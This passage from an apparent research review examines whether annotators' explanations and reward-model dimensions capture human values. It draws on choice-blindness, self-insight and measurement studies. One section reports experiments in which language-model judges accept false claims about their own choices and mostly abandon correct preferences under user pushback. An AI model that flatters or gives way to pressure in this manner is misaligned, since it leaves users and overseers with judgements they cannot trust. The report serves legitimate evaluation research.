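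Nisbett and Bellows tested this account in an experiment. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how each fact had influenced their ratings. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how each fact would influence such ratings. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated with the facts' true effects at 0.94, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

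By the same rule, annotators' explanations are evidence of what moved them only if those explanations match the active features more often than outsiders' guesses do.

These studies are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Each correlation in the job applicant experiment rests on only five facts, so an observed correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.9. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They also accept that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review of earlier research selective and objects that participants may have responded to what the experimenters seemed to expect.

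### Defending the choice one didn't make

*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes how Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested people's explanations of their choices in 2005. Participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. After the experiment, 70% were still undetected, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some participants explained their choice with features that only the swapped-in face had.

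Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that explanations for swapped and unswapped faces did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity or emotion. A researcher reading only the explanations therefore could not have relied on these qualities to tell whether people were explaining choices they had actually made.

However, pupil measurements and behavior in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* suggest that some people who don't report a swap have detected it at some level. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people can also come to like the rejected option more after an experimenter presents it as their choice.

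### Swapping AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to annotating AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. For ten of the choices, participants then saw one answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and were asked for a reason. On four of these pages, the answer was the one they had rejected. They couldn't go back to compare the two.

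Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, so 91% went undetected. Language models sorted the written reasons by the answer they fitted, and Wu reports that people checked the results.

| What the participant wrote after a swap | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| A reason that fits the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| A reason that fits the answer shown | 42 | 21% |
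| Something too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

In one of the 42 cases, a participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The swapped-in answer wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and sun. The participant praised this claim as "specific and accurate".

Such cases were not typical. When participants missed a swap and gave a reason that could be traced to one of the two answers, the reason fitted the answer they had really chosen 62% of the time. These participants may have remembered what they liked and never reread the answer on the page. Vague reasons were more common than either kind, but they would not help to validate any dimension because they would suit almost any answer.

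The 91% also overstates how many people were fooled. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant mentioned it in their written reason, but nine people who never mentioned one described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. That brings the number who showed some awareness to 20 of the 50 participants. Wu's confidence interval of 86% to 94% treats the 200 cases as independent, even though each participant contributed four. If detections were independent, about 34 participants would have missed all four swaps, but 39 did.

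The pairs may also have made swaps hard to notice. Wu excluded only pairs with nearly identical texts, so some of the remaining answers could still have been very similar. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that the answers in many pairs were hard to choose between. Most annotation work doesn't involve a page that shows one answer alone, so the rate in practice could be different.

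Wu's experiment casts doubt on annotators' explanations much more than on their labels. Someone can pick the better answer for a good reason, trust the page that follows, and find something to praise in the text it shows, so an undetected swap doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary. Testing this would require presenting the same pair again later, which Wu did not do. A reward model learns from the choice, which participants made before the swap. This weakens Wu's suggestion that people who silently notice a swap "produce the same corrupted training signal" as those who don't.

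### Language models as judges

Language models can replace human annotators, so Wu tested whether fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, would accept a choice they had not made. Each model chose between two answers in 200 pairs and gave its reasons. The experimenter then thanked it for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%.

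A model can reread its earlier message, so it can correct the experimenter without any insight into how it chose. Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had stated a choice without giving reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of false claims rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also accepted significantly more. Six models still detected nearly all of the false claims, so the surge "from near-zero to over 50%" described in Wu's abstract was not typical.

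Most models gave in when the experimenter correctly named their choice but said the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider. Of the thirteen models that Wu tested properly on this, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. This is a different failure from not knowing what one chose, but it also makes a judge's reasons unreliable.

Wu reports that models accepted false claims more often when their original preference was weak. However, Wu calls a preference weak when it disagreed with the human label, which is a poor measure of how sure the model was.

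### How many wrong labels does it take?

Wu also trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with two billion, on HH-RLHF after reversing a random share of the labels. The reward margin is the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers on test pairs. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, and reversing about 33% halved the larger model's. Accuracy changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

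The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, so A's correct lead is 1.39 points. If someone reverses 20% of the labels at random, A will win 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time in the data, and the best-fitting lead falls to 0.75. The model still ranks A above B. A reward model should learn smaller margins from noisier data, so a smaller margin doesn't by itself mean that the model has learned the wrong preferences.

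Label errors do more damage when they cluster in pairs with small margins. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest margins, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed labels had the largest margins. Annotators could plausibly make most of their mistakes on close calls, but the results of the human experiment don't show whether they missed more swaps on such pairs.

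In another test, a chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, the altered reward models picked the best, and the model trained on unaltered labels graded their picks. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random ones, although the altered model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers. An ordinary accuracy test would catch this problem, because labels reversed half the time contain no information and accuracy falls to chance. Wu nevertheless presents it as damage that accuracy cannot reveal.

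Reversed labels could distort the learned dimensions before they reduce accuracy. With half the labels reversed, the smaller model ranked answers partly by length (a rank correlation of 0.39), although the labels did not reward length. A researcher who found a "length" dimension in that model would be wrong to attribute it to the annotators.

None of this shows what share of real labels are wrong. Wu notes that researchers and annotators agreed on 63% of HH-RLHF labels and infers that 10% to 15% are noise. If each pair had one right answer, and the two groups made errors independently and at the same rate, 63% agreement would mean that each group was wrong about 24% of the time.

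### Inferring what mattered

Researchers can estimate what influenced a person's judgements by collecting many of them, instead of asking for a reason after each one. The idea comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who compared judgement to viewing a distant object through a lens. A doctor, for example, can't see heart disease directly, so she combines cues such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol into a judgement. Brunswik's lens model describes both how well each cue predicts the disease and how much weight the doctor gives it. When people judge how much they like an answer, there is no separate fact to check against, so only the second part of the model applies.

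Judgement analysis estimates those weights by regression. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, fitted a separate model for each British family doctor in the study, because an average across doctors might not describe any of them.

Suppose an annotator gives each of eight answers a score out of 100, with one answer for each combination of warm or cold, accurate or inaccurate, and long or short.

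| | Short, inaccurate | Short, accurate | Long, inaccurate | Long, accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 27 | 47 | 45 | 65 |
| Warm | 31 | 59 | 49 | 77 |

If each cue counts as +1 when the answer is warm, accurate or long and as −1 otherwise, the regression gives

rating ≈ 50 + 4 × warmth + 12 × accuracy + 9 × length.

This comes within two points of every rating. Making an answer warm moves the warmth cue from −1 to +1, which adds 8 points on average. The researcher then asks the annotator to divide 100% among the three qualities by how much each mattered.

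| Quality | Effect on rating | Inferred weight | Self-reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 8 points | 16% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 24 points | 48% | 60% |
| Length | 18 points | 36% | 5% |

The annotator's inferred and reported weights correlate at only 0.32. She is right that accuracy matters most to her ratings, but she thinks she hardly cares about length. A researcher who relied on her account to validate three dimensions would have confirmed "warmth" and "accuracy" and rejected "length", even though length affects the annotator's ratings more than twice as much as warmth does.

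The regression could also be wrong. If the annotator likes examples and the long answers contain more of them, the regression gives weight to length even though she correctly reports that length didn't matter. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, argues that inferred and stated weights are two separate attempts to recover how someone judges. When they disagree, either may be wrong. Recovering how someone judges chatbot answers is harder because the answers' qualities usually vary together and nobody has listed all the cues.

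### Recognizing one's own policy

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) compared the two kinds of weights among British family doctors who prescribed drugs to lower cholesterol and other blood fats. They measured each doctor's insight by how closely her stated policy matched her inferred one. In her thesis, Harries found that doctors tended to overrate certain cues. Their stated policies reflected what they had chosen to look at more than what had affected their decisions. Annotators might likewise report what they paid attention to, such as whether a claim was true, when something else determined their choice.

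People may be better at recognizing their policy than at putting it into numbers. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, showed people sets of inferred policies and asked them to find their own. Many succeeded, even though earlier research had concluded from stated weights that people had little self-insight. The annotator in the example might likewise pick out "16% warmth, 48% accuracy, 36% length" from a set of policies despite having stated quite different weights.

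Evidence from doctors is less encouraging. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own treatment policies from a set that included their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than those inferred from their prescriptions. Being as recognizable as the stated policies is a modest achievement for the inferred ones if the doctors recognized neither very well. The paper also tests and rejects the idea that doctors have insight they can't state.

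### When people do know

The strongest evidence for self-insight comes from a recent study with better methods, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between movies, with each option rated on nine attributes, such as a home's size or a movie's plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Morris and colleagues compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices, allowing for shortcuts such as deciding by a single attribute.

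The reported and inferred weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of movies. When 147 decision scientists predicted the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44. About half the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those participants were excluded.

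Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. The observers' correlations were 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for movies, even though the participants received no bonus for accuracy. So participants knew something about their choices that an outsider with the same evidence could not infer.

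The conflict with the earlier studies may be smaller than it looks. Morris and colleagues' participants saw nine named attributes on every trial and knew from the start that they should notice how they chose. In the stocking study, the real cause was one nobody would think to consider. Annotators of AI answers are somewhere in between. They read free text without a list of attributes, and they respond both to obvious features, such as a wrong answer, and to ones they would find odd, such as position. The reasons they give should be better evidence for an "accuracy" dimension than for or against a "length" dimension. Giving annotators a list of qualities before they start would probably improve their reports, though it might also change their choices.

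### Editing an inferred profile

If people can recognize their preferences more easily than they can state them, a system could infer the preferences first and let people correct the result. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (Allen, Moussa and Liu, 2019) describes an early prototype that learns from a user's choices between cars and shows her a ranking of attributes. She can then reorder the ranking, for example by moving price above the number of seats. The program treats each correction as a strict rule, so if she is wrong about her own preferences, her correction would still override any number of her choices. Allen and colleagues had not yet tested the prototype with users.

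Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, developed a method that combines corrections with choices and tested it on about 900 people. A language model first writes reasons for choosing each of two options. Language models then condense many such reasons into a short list of dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for movies or "privacy" for moral dilemmas. For each dimension, a language model judges which option in a pair has more of that quality, and a regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best reproduces these judgements. Each direction is therefore named before it is computed, unlike a principal component.

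Like the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, the language model lists reasons that would be plausible for anyone. This works well if people choose for plausible reasons, but the model would probably never list a preference for the option on the right.

Participants made 20 choices. Some of them saw, after each choice, what the model had inferred about them on the three dimensions where the options differed most. One group could keep or remove each inference. Another could change it on a five-point scale from "skip" to "love". The system averaged a participant's feedback on each dimension to get a set of expected weights θ̄ (removed inferences counted as zero), and then looked for the weights θ that minimize

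choice loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The choice loss is low when θ predicts the participant's choices well. The second term discourages large weights, and the third pulls θ toward the feedback. A larger μ makes θ depend more on what people say and less on what they choose.

Even without feedback, ten named dimensions predicted choices better than ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for movies. Ten principal components did about as well as the named dimensions for movies and somewhat worse for dilemmas. The table compares results for the named dimensions with and without feedback. Participants compared a profile based on their choices and feedback with one based only on their choices, and rated predictions from the model behind each profile. Positive numbers mean the version with feedback did better.

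| Task and type of feedback | Accuracy (points) | Preference for the profile | Rating of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, five-point scale | +2.3 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Movies, keep or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Movies, five-point scale | +2.6 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the −0.7. In three of the four groups, people's corrections contained information about their choices that the model had missed. The corrections helped most after only a few choices, and less as more choices came in.

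People who kept or removed inferences about movies clearly preferred the profile that used their feedback, although the feedback did not improve predictions. This may be partly because participants judged profiles built with settings fixed in advance, while Wojtowicz and colleagues measured accuracy with settings they tuned afterwards. But a participant who has just deleted "loves action" will naturally prefer a profile without it, whether or not her choices depend on action. The annotator in the earlier example would probably approve of a profile that left out length.

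The inferences on the screen could also have influenced the choices. Someone who reads that she loves suspense may choose a thriller next to be consistent, much as people can come to like a face that an experimenter falsely says they chose. Her feedback would then predict her later choices partly because the system had shaped those choices. Testing the profile on choices participants made before seeing any inference would rule this out.

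### The need for someone else's profile

People also agree with profiles that aren't based on them. Bertram Forer demonstrated this in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, gave them all the same personality sketch, supposedly based on their individual answers. He took most of it from an astrology book, and its statements fit almost anyone, such as that the reader is sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. On average, the students rated how well the sketch described them at about 4.3 out of 5.

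A profile of someone's taste in AI answers could easily have the same flaw. Nearly everyone would accept "You like clear, practical answers, but not at the expense of accuracy". If 85% of users endorse their profiles, that means little unless we know how many would also accept a stranger's profile as their own.

A control profile provides that comparison. Each participant sees two profiles, one inferred from their own choices and one from another participant's, and picks the one that describes them better. Both profiles use the same format and equally flattering wording. If the profiles contain nothing personal, about half the participants will pick their own. With 100 participants, guessing would rarely produce more than 60 correct picks, so 70 would be good evidence that the profiles capture real differences between people. Reilly and Doherty's lineups included this control, because people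 had to find their own policy among others.

In Wojtowicz and colleagues' comparison, both profiles came from the participant's own choices, so the preference for one of them shows that people like to see their corrections reflected, not that either profile is specific to them. Their test of predictions is stricter. Participants rated predictions about particular pairs of options, usually ones on which the two models disagreed, so a model couldn't satisfy everyone by being vague.

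The choice of stranger affects the result. Two people who both like accurate, concise answers may have nearly identical profiles, so a participant's failure to tell them apart doesn't show that hers is wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing strangers whose profiles differ from the participant's on several dimensions, and by asking about each statement separately. Suppose participants accept "prefers paragraphs to bulleted lists" in 70% of cases when it comes from their own profile and 30% when it comes from a stranger's, but accept "values accuracy" 95% of the time in both. The second statement may be true of all of them, but only the first gives evidence that the model learned something from their individual choices.

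## Does a dimension mean the same thing across people, and when is it a value?

Almost anyone would say they value helpful answers, but one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues note that repeating the question wouldn't reveal this difference, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" gives consistent, sincere answers. A measure has measurement invariance if it means the same thing in different groups or settings, and checking for that requires a different kind of test.

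### Testing the word "helpful"

One such test, differential item functioning, comes from education, where examiners use it to find questions that are unfair to one group of students. They compare students of equal ability from different groups. If one group does worse on a question, the question measures something besides ability. For example, a math problem about baseball statistics may be harder for students who are good at math but have never watched a game.

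To apply this to AI answers, a researcher has two groups of annotators say whether each of several hundred answers is helpful. She also needs a matching score that works the same way for both groups, such as how many of the facts the user needs are in the answer. She then fits a logistic regression:

P(annotator calls the answer helpful) = σ(a + bm + cg + dmg)

The matching score, m, is in standard deviations from the average, and g is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. If both groups use "helpful" in the same way, c and d are zero apart from sampling error. A nonzero c means one group uses the word more freely, and a nonzero d means its use depends more on facts in one group than in the other. In this invented result, a and c are 0, b is 2 and d is −1.5.

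| Facts in the answer | First group says "helpful" | Second group says "helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 12% | 38% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| One standard deviation above average | 88% | 62% |

The first group's judgements of helpfulness depend mainly on facts, while the second group's must depend largely on something else. Comparing the groups' averages would not reveal this difference, because both groups call about half the answers helpful. Adding a score for how comforting each answer is would show whether comfort is what the second group means by "helpful".

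The test doesn't show why the groups differ. They may understand the word "helpful" differently, or they may understand it the same way but need different things from an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the remedy depends on which is true. If the groups read the word differently, researchers should fix the question, and if they want different things, personalization may be appropriate. To find out, researchers could ask both groups which answers are informative, which are comforting and which they would rather receive. If the groups agree on all three, they differed only over the word "helpful".

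The result also depends on the matching score. If that score is biased toward one group, the test can show a difference where there is none or miss a real one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing for differential item functioning but don't run such a test on AI annotations. They also suggest cognitive interviews, in which annotators explain how they understood a question.

An algorithm gives an answer the same score on a latent dimension no matter who reads it, but the dimension's name may describe some readers' perceptions better than others'. Some people find exclamation marks friendly and others find them pushy. A "warmth" dimension that tracks exclamation marks could correlate with warmth ratings at 0.7 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. A single pooled correlation, like those in the multitrait-multimethod table, would hide this difference.

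### Why a preference can change sign

Preferences can differ as much between settings as between people. When Movva and colleagues compared datasets, they found several features that helped an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another, including the informal tone that Arena users liked and PRISM annotators disliked. Flippant jokes in place of advice helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stresses harms and negative consequences helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment.

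Different questions, rather than different values, could explain why Reddit users seem to value humor and HH-RLHF annotators don't. Suppose that everyone prefers the more informal answer 60% of the time in casual conversations and 30% of the time on contested topics such as abortion. In a dataset with 80% casual conversations and 20% contested topics, the informal answer wins 54% of comparisons. If those proportions are swapped, it wins 36%, so the measured preference reverses even though the people are the same. PRISM encouraged its annotators to discuss contested topics, so its mix of questions may be part of the explanation.

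The answers differ too. People wrote the Reddit comments, while language models wrote the answers in HH-RLHF, so the jokes on Reddit may simply be better. The preferences also come from different sources. An annotator made each choice in HH-RLHF, while the Reddit preferences come from many users' upvotes. Movva and colleagues kept only Reddit pairs in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other comment.

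Even the feature's name may mean different things in different datasets. GPT-5-mini labelled which answer in each pair was more informal, so each label depends on the other answer. On Reddit, where most comments are casual, the more informal one may be full of slang, while in PRISM it may have nothing more informal than an exclamation mark. People could check this by rating the informality of answers from both datasets on the same scale.

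Researchers could separate these explanations by having Arena users and PRISM annotators judge pairs from both datasets. If both groups prefer informal answers in one dataset but not the other, the questions or answers explain the difference. If only one group prefers informal answers, and does so in both datasets, the difference comes from the people judging. Even then, the groups may share a value. For example, both could believe that serious questions deserve serious answers but disagree about which questions are serious.

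The cause matters to developers who train one reward model on several datasets. If informality raises the win rate by 15 points in one half of the data and lowers it by 15 in the other, the model may learn to give informality no weight, even though both groups care about it.

### How much annotators differ

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so we can compare annotators within one dataset. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the individual coefficients that Movva and colleagues estimated for five features. The last column shows the share of annotators whose preference would be opposite to the average if the coefficients follow a bell curve. The 18% is the researchers' own estimate.

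| Feature | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation | Against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of an itemized list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafts in prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Concrete, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| No discussion of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

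The standard deviation of annotators' coefficients for paragraphs is almost twice the next largest, which is 0.22. An annotator one standard deviation above the mean has a coefficient of 0.05 and hardly cares about the format. An annotator one standard deviation below has a coefficient of −0.79, so each additional standard deviation of the feature more than halves the odds that she picks the answer. The average describes neither well. By contrast, almost everyone likes practical suggestions, though some like them more than others.

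The share against the average is a poor measure of disagreement on its own. In the row for food, 39% would go against the average, but few annotators have a strong preference either way.

The ranking of features by disagreement seems fairly reliable. When Movva and colleagues split the annotators into two random halves and repeated the analysis, the two rankings correlated at 0.77.

They also tested whether the effects depended on annotators' country, age, gender, education or politics. For each feature, they compared a regression that used one coefficient for everyone with one that allowed each group its own. This resembles a test of differential item functioning, but it can only show whether a feature affects the groups' choices differently, not whether its name means the same thing to them. Differences between groups were statistically significant for 17 of the 155 combinations of a feature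 and an annotator characteristic. For example, the effect of paragraphs varied with age, gender and education, while the effect of cultural or spiritual reflections varied most clearly with politics.

Some of these differences could come from a few individuals. The regressions have no term for individual annotators, so they treat 100 choices by one person like single choices by 100 people. If 200 annotators who each made 100 choices were divided at random into two groups, the groups' coefficients would differ significantly about 40% of the time at the usual 5% level, because individuals differ so much over paragraphs. The published results use a stricter threshold to correct for multiple tests, and the strongest would probably remain significant if the analysis accounted for repeated choices by the same person. The weaker ones need to be retested that way.

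### From a taste to a value

A preference for paragraphs is a taste, even if a person has it all her life. Before calling a dimension a value, researchers need evidence that it works as a standard. It should hold across situations, people should endorse it on reflection, and it should fit what other sources show about human values.

It is hard to judge whether a dimension is stable across situations, because the same value can lead people to prefer opposite cues. A kind writer may use exclamation marks in a birthday message and none in a letter of condolence. A dimension that tracks exclamation marks would change sign between the two, while one that tracks kindness would not. The conflicting preferences about jokes suggest that "jokes" is a poor name for whatever value is involved, but they don't show that people's values are unstable. A fair test would vary the situation and the cues while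 keeping the supposed value the same.

Reflection matters because people can regret a preference. Someone may choose flattering feedback on her essays all week, then want less of it once she sees that it missed her mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation. To test whether people endorse a preference, a researcher could show them the pattern in their choices and its drawbacks, then ask whether they want more or less of what they have been choosing. If the preference is for accuracy, she could ask how much longer they would wait for a more accurate answer.

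It also matters when people are asked what they prefer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent her longer-term commitments. It adds that both a system that respects people and one that shapes what they want can satisfy expressed preferences. If users come to like flattery after months with a flattering chatbot, their endorsement is weak evidence that they valued it all along. New users would provide a useful comparison.

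An independent theory of values can help researchers judge whether a dimension is a value. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values in 1992: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He defines values as broad goals that guide people across situations and that people rank by importance. He arranges the ten in a circle. Neighboring values, such as conformity and tradition, tend to matter to the same people, while opposite values, such as conformity and self-direction, tend to conflict.

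One feature in Community Alignment, "promotes traditional, cautious, authority-respecting choices", seems to match part of Schwartz's circle of values. To test this, a researcher could give the annotators Schwartz's questionnaire and compare their answers with their individual coefficients for the feature. If the match is real, the coefficients should be highest among people who put tradition, conformity and security first, and lowest among those who put self-direction and stimulation first. They should have little relation to the values in between. A feature is unlikely to fit this whole pattern by chance, and a formatting preference, such as a taste for paragraphs, should not fit it.

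A failure to find a correlation would be harder to interpret. If every annotator valued benevolence equally, there would be no differences in benevolence for a kindness dimension to correlate with. Schwartz also doesn't list accuracy separately, though many people would call it a value in an answer.

### Comparing reward models with public rankings

Researchers can also compare a reward model's scores with what people outside its training data say they rank highly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used data from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia, which can be things, people or concepts, and asks, "Which do you rank higher?" The data contained 1.8 million comparisons by 12,515 users. The researchers used ten reward models to score each of about 7,500 items as an answer to the question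 of what is the greatest thing, person or concept ever.

The models' rankings had an average Kendall rank correlation of 0.29 with the public's, ranging from 0.22 to 0.39. At 0.29, a model and the public put two random items in the same order about 65% of the time. Two models did so about 78% of the time (a correlation of 0.55).

The public ranked "the universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th with the public and 5,913th with the models, and "Black people" ranked about 203rd and 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful answers taught the models to give low scores to words that often appeared in rejected answers. If so, a dimension named "harmlessness" could partly measure whether a group is mentioned, which would be a serious failure of discriminant validity.

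The public ranking is an imperfect measure of human values too. The website's users are not a representative sample, and some items appeared in only six comparisons, while "Evolution" appeared in 3,195. Users and models were also asked different questions. A user may "rank" the universe above love because it is bigger or more important, without thinking it "greater". Users also saw pictures, which the models did not. Some of the disagreement between people and models may therefore come from these differences in the task, and some of the agreement between models may come from all ten having the same task.

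In a separate test with one-word answers, the models also tended to give more common words higher scores, although how common a word is has no obvious connection to value. After the researchers accounted for how positive the words were, this held for eight of the ten models when the question was about the worst thing ever, for five when it was about the greatest and for two when it was about the best. Christian and colleagues think this preference may have come from the language models on which the reward models were built.

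### What comes from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a base model, a language model already trained on large amounts of text (called pretraining), and training it further on people's choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the base model affects which values a reward model seems to hold. They compared ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, using a list of words that experts had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (such as "love" and "family").

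Across 27 wordings of a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. On average, the ten answers that the Gemma reward models scored highest included five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama reward models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

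The base models showed the same difference before anyone trained them to score answers. To compare two base models on a word, Christian and colleagues calculated

½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is the probability that the first model answers with the word and q is the probability for the second. The first factor keeps very unlikely words from dominating. If Gemma answers "Love" 40% of the time and Llama 10%, the score is −0.35. If the probabilities are one in a million and one in a billion, the ratio is much larger but the score is practically zero. In all 21 comparisons of a Gemma with a Llama model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", meaning that Llama leaned toward freedom and Gemma toward love.

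These results don't rule out that developers trained Llama and Gemma reward models on different choices. In the 2026 study, researchers therefore trained a reward model on each base with the same 77,000 comparisons and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training, narrowed for about the first third, and never closed. In further runs, largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. But a large gap remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved more of the base model.

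This is strong evidence that the base model causes part of the difference, because the annotators' choices were identical. It isn't evidence that the base model overrode what annotators wanted. Preference data probably contain few comparisons between "love" and "freedom" as one-word answers, and a reward model may rely on its base model where the data are thin. The annotators' choices seem to have narrowed the gap, as Gemma's reward model came to favor words such as "choice" and Llama's came to favor words such as "families".

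Communion is close to warmth, so a researcher who finds a strong "warmth" dimension in a Gemma reward model could attribute to the annotators a value that came mostly from Gemma. Luo and colleagues' method could lead to this mistake because it takes its dimensions from the embeddings of one Gemma and one Llama reward model. Movva and colleagues partly avoid the problem by estimating a feature's effect directly from people's choices, though their embedding model still determines which features they can find.

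Training several base models on the same choices would help show whether a dimension comes from those choices or from the base model. If "warmth" affects scores similarly with every base model, it more likely comes from the choices. This isn't proof, because base models learn from overlapping text. Training on randomly shuffled choices would be a further check, because if a dimension still affects scores in the same way, that effect can't come from the annotators.

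### Are preferences the right evidence for values?

Even a reward model that learned only from annotators would be learning from their choices, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether choices are the right kind of evidence for values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of preferences in place of values to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose.

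Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference contains too little information to represent a value. It ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. Philosophers call values such as humor, health and helpfulness thick concepts because they describe a thing as well as evaluate it. Two annotators may both prefer answer A, one because it is funny and the other because it is short. Someone who knows only their choices can't predict which of them will like a long joke.

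They also deny that people can always weigh their values against one another. Their example is a choice between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a rich one without political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this. Suppose an annotator is torn between an honest, painful answer and a kind, evasive one, and picks each half the time. The model gives the two answers equal scores. If a useful detail is normally worth 0.4 points, adding it to the honest answer should raise the chance that she picks it to 60%. If she still picks each answer half the time, the equal scores did not mean that she found the original answers equally good.

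A third argument, made in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), is that annotators' choices are better understood as "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. An annotator who picks a refusal may be judging that a good assistant would refuse, even though she would have enjoyed the other answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose aligning AI systems with standards that fit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. This could also explain some conflicts between datasets, since a joke that suits a forum may be wrong for an assistant giving medical advice.

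A defender of preferences can reply that values must show up in some of a person's choices. If someone says she values honesty but never gives up anything for it, we have reason to doubt her. A single choice doesn't reveal the reason behind it, but many choices can if the options vary in the right ways. The annotators who liked A for different reasons would choose differently between a long joke and a short, dull answer. The torn annotator's case also supports the defender, because another choice showed what was wrong with the equal scores.

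The proposed alternative, a negotiated standard for a good assistant, also needs evidence from people. Stakeholders have to judge and choose between drafts, and wording can influence them just as it influences annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their concerns about measurement to every use of human judgement as ground truth, including the written principles behind constitutional AI. Replacing preferences with principles therefore doesn't remove the need to check what people meant.

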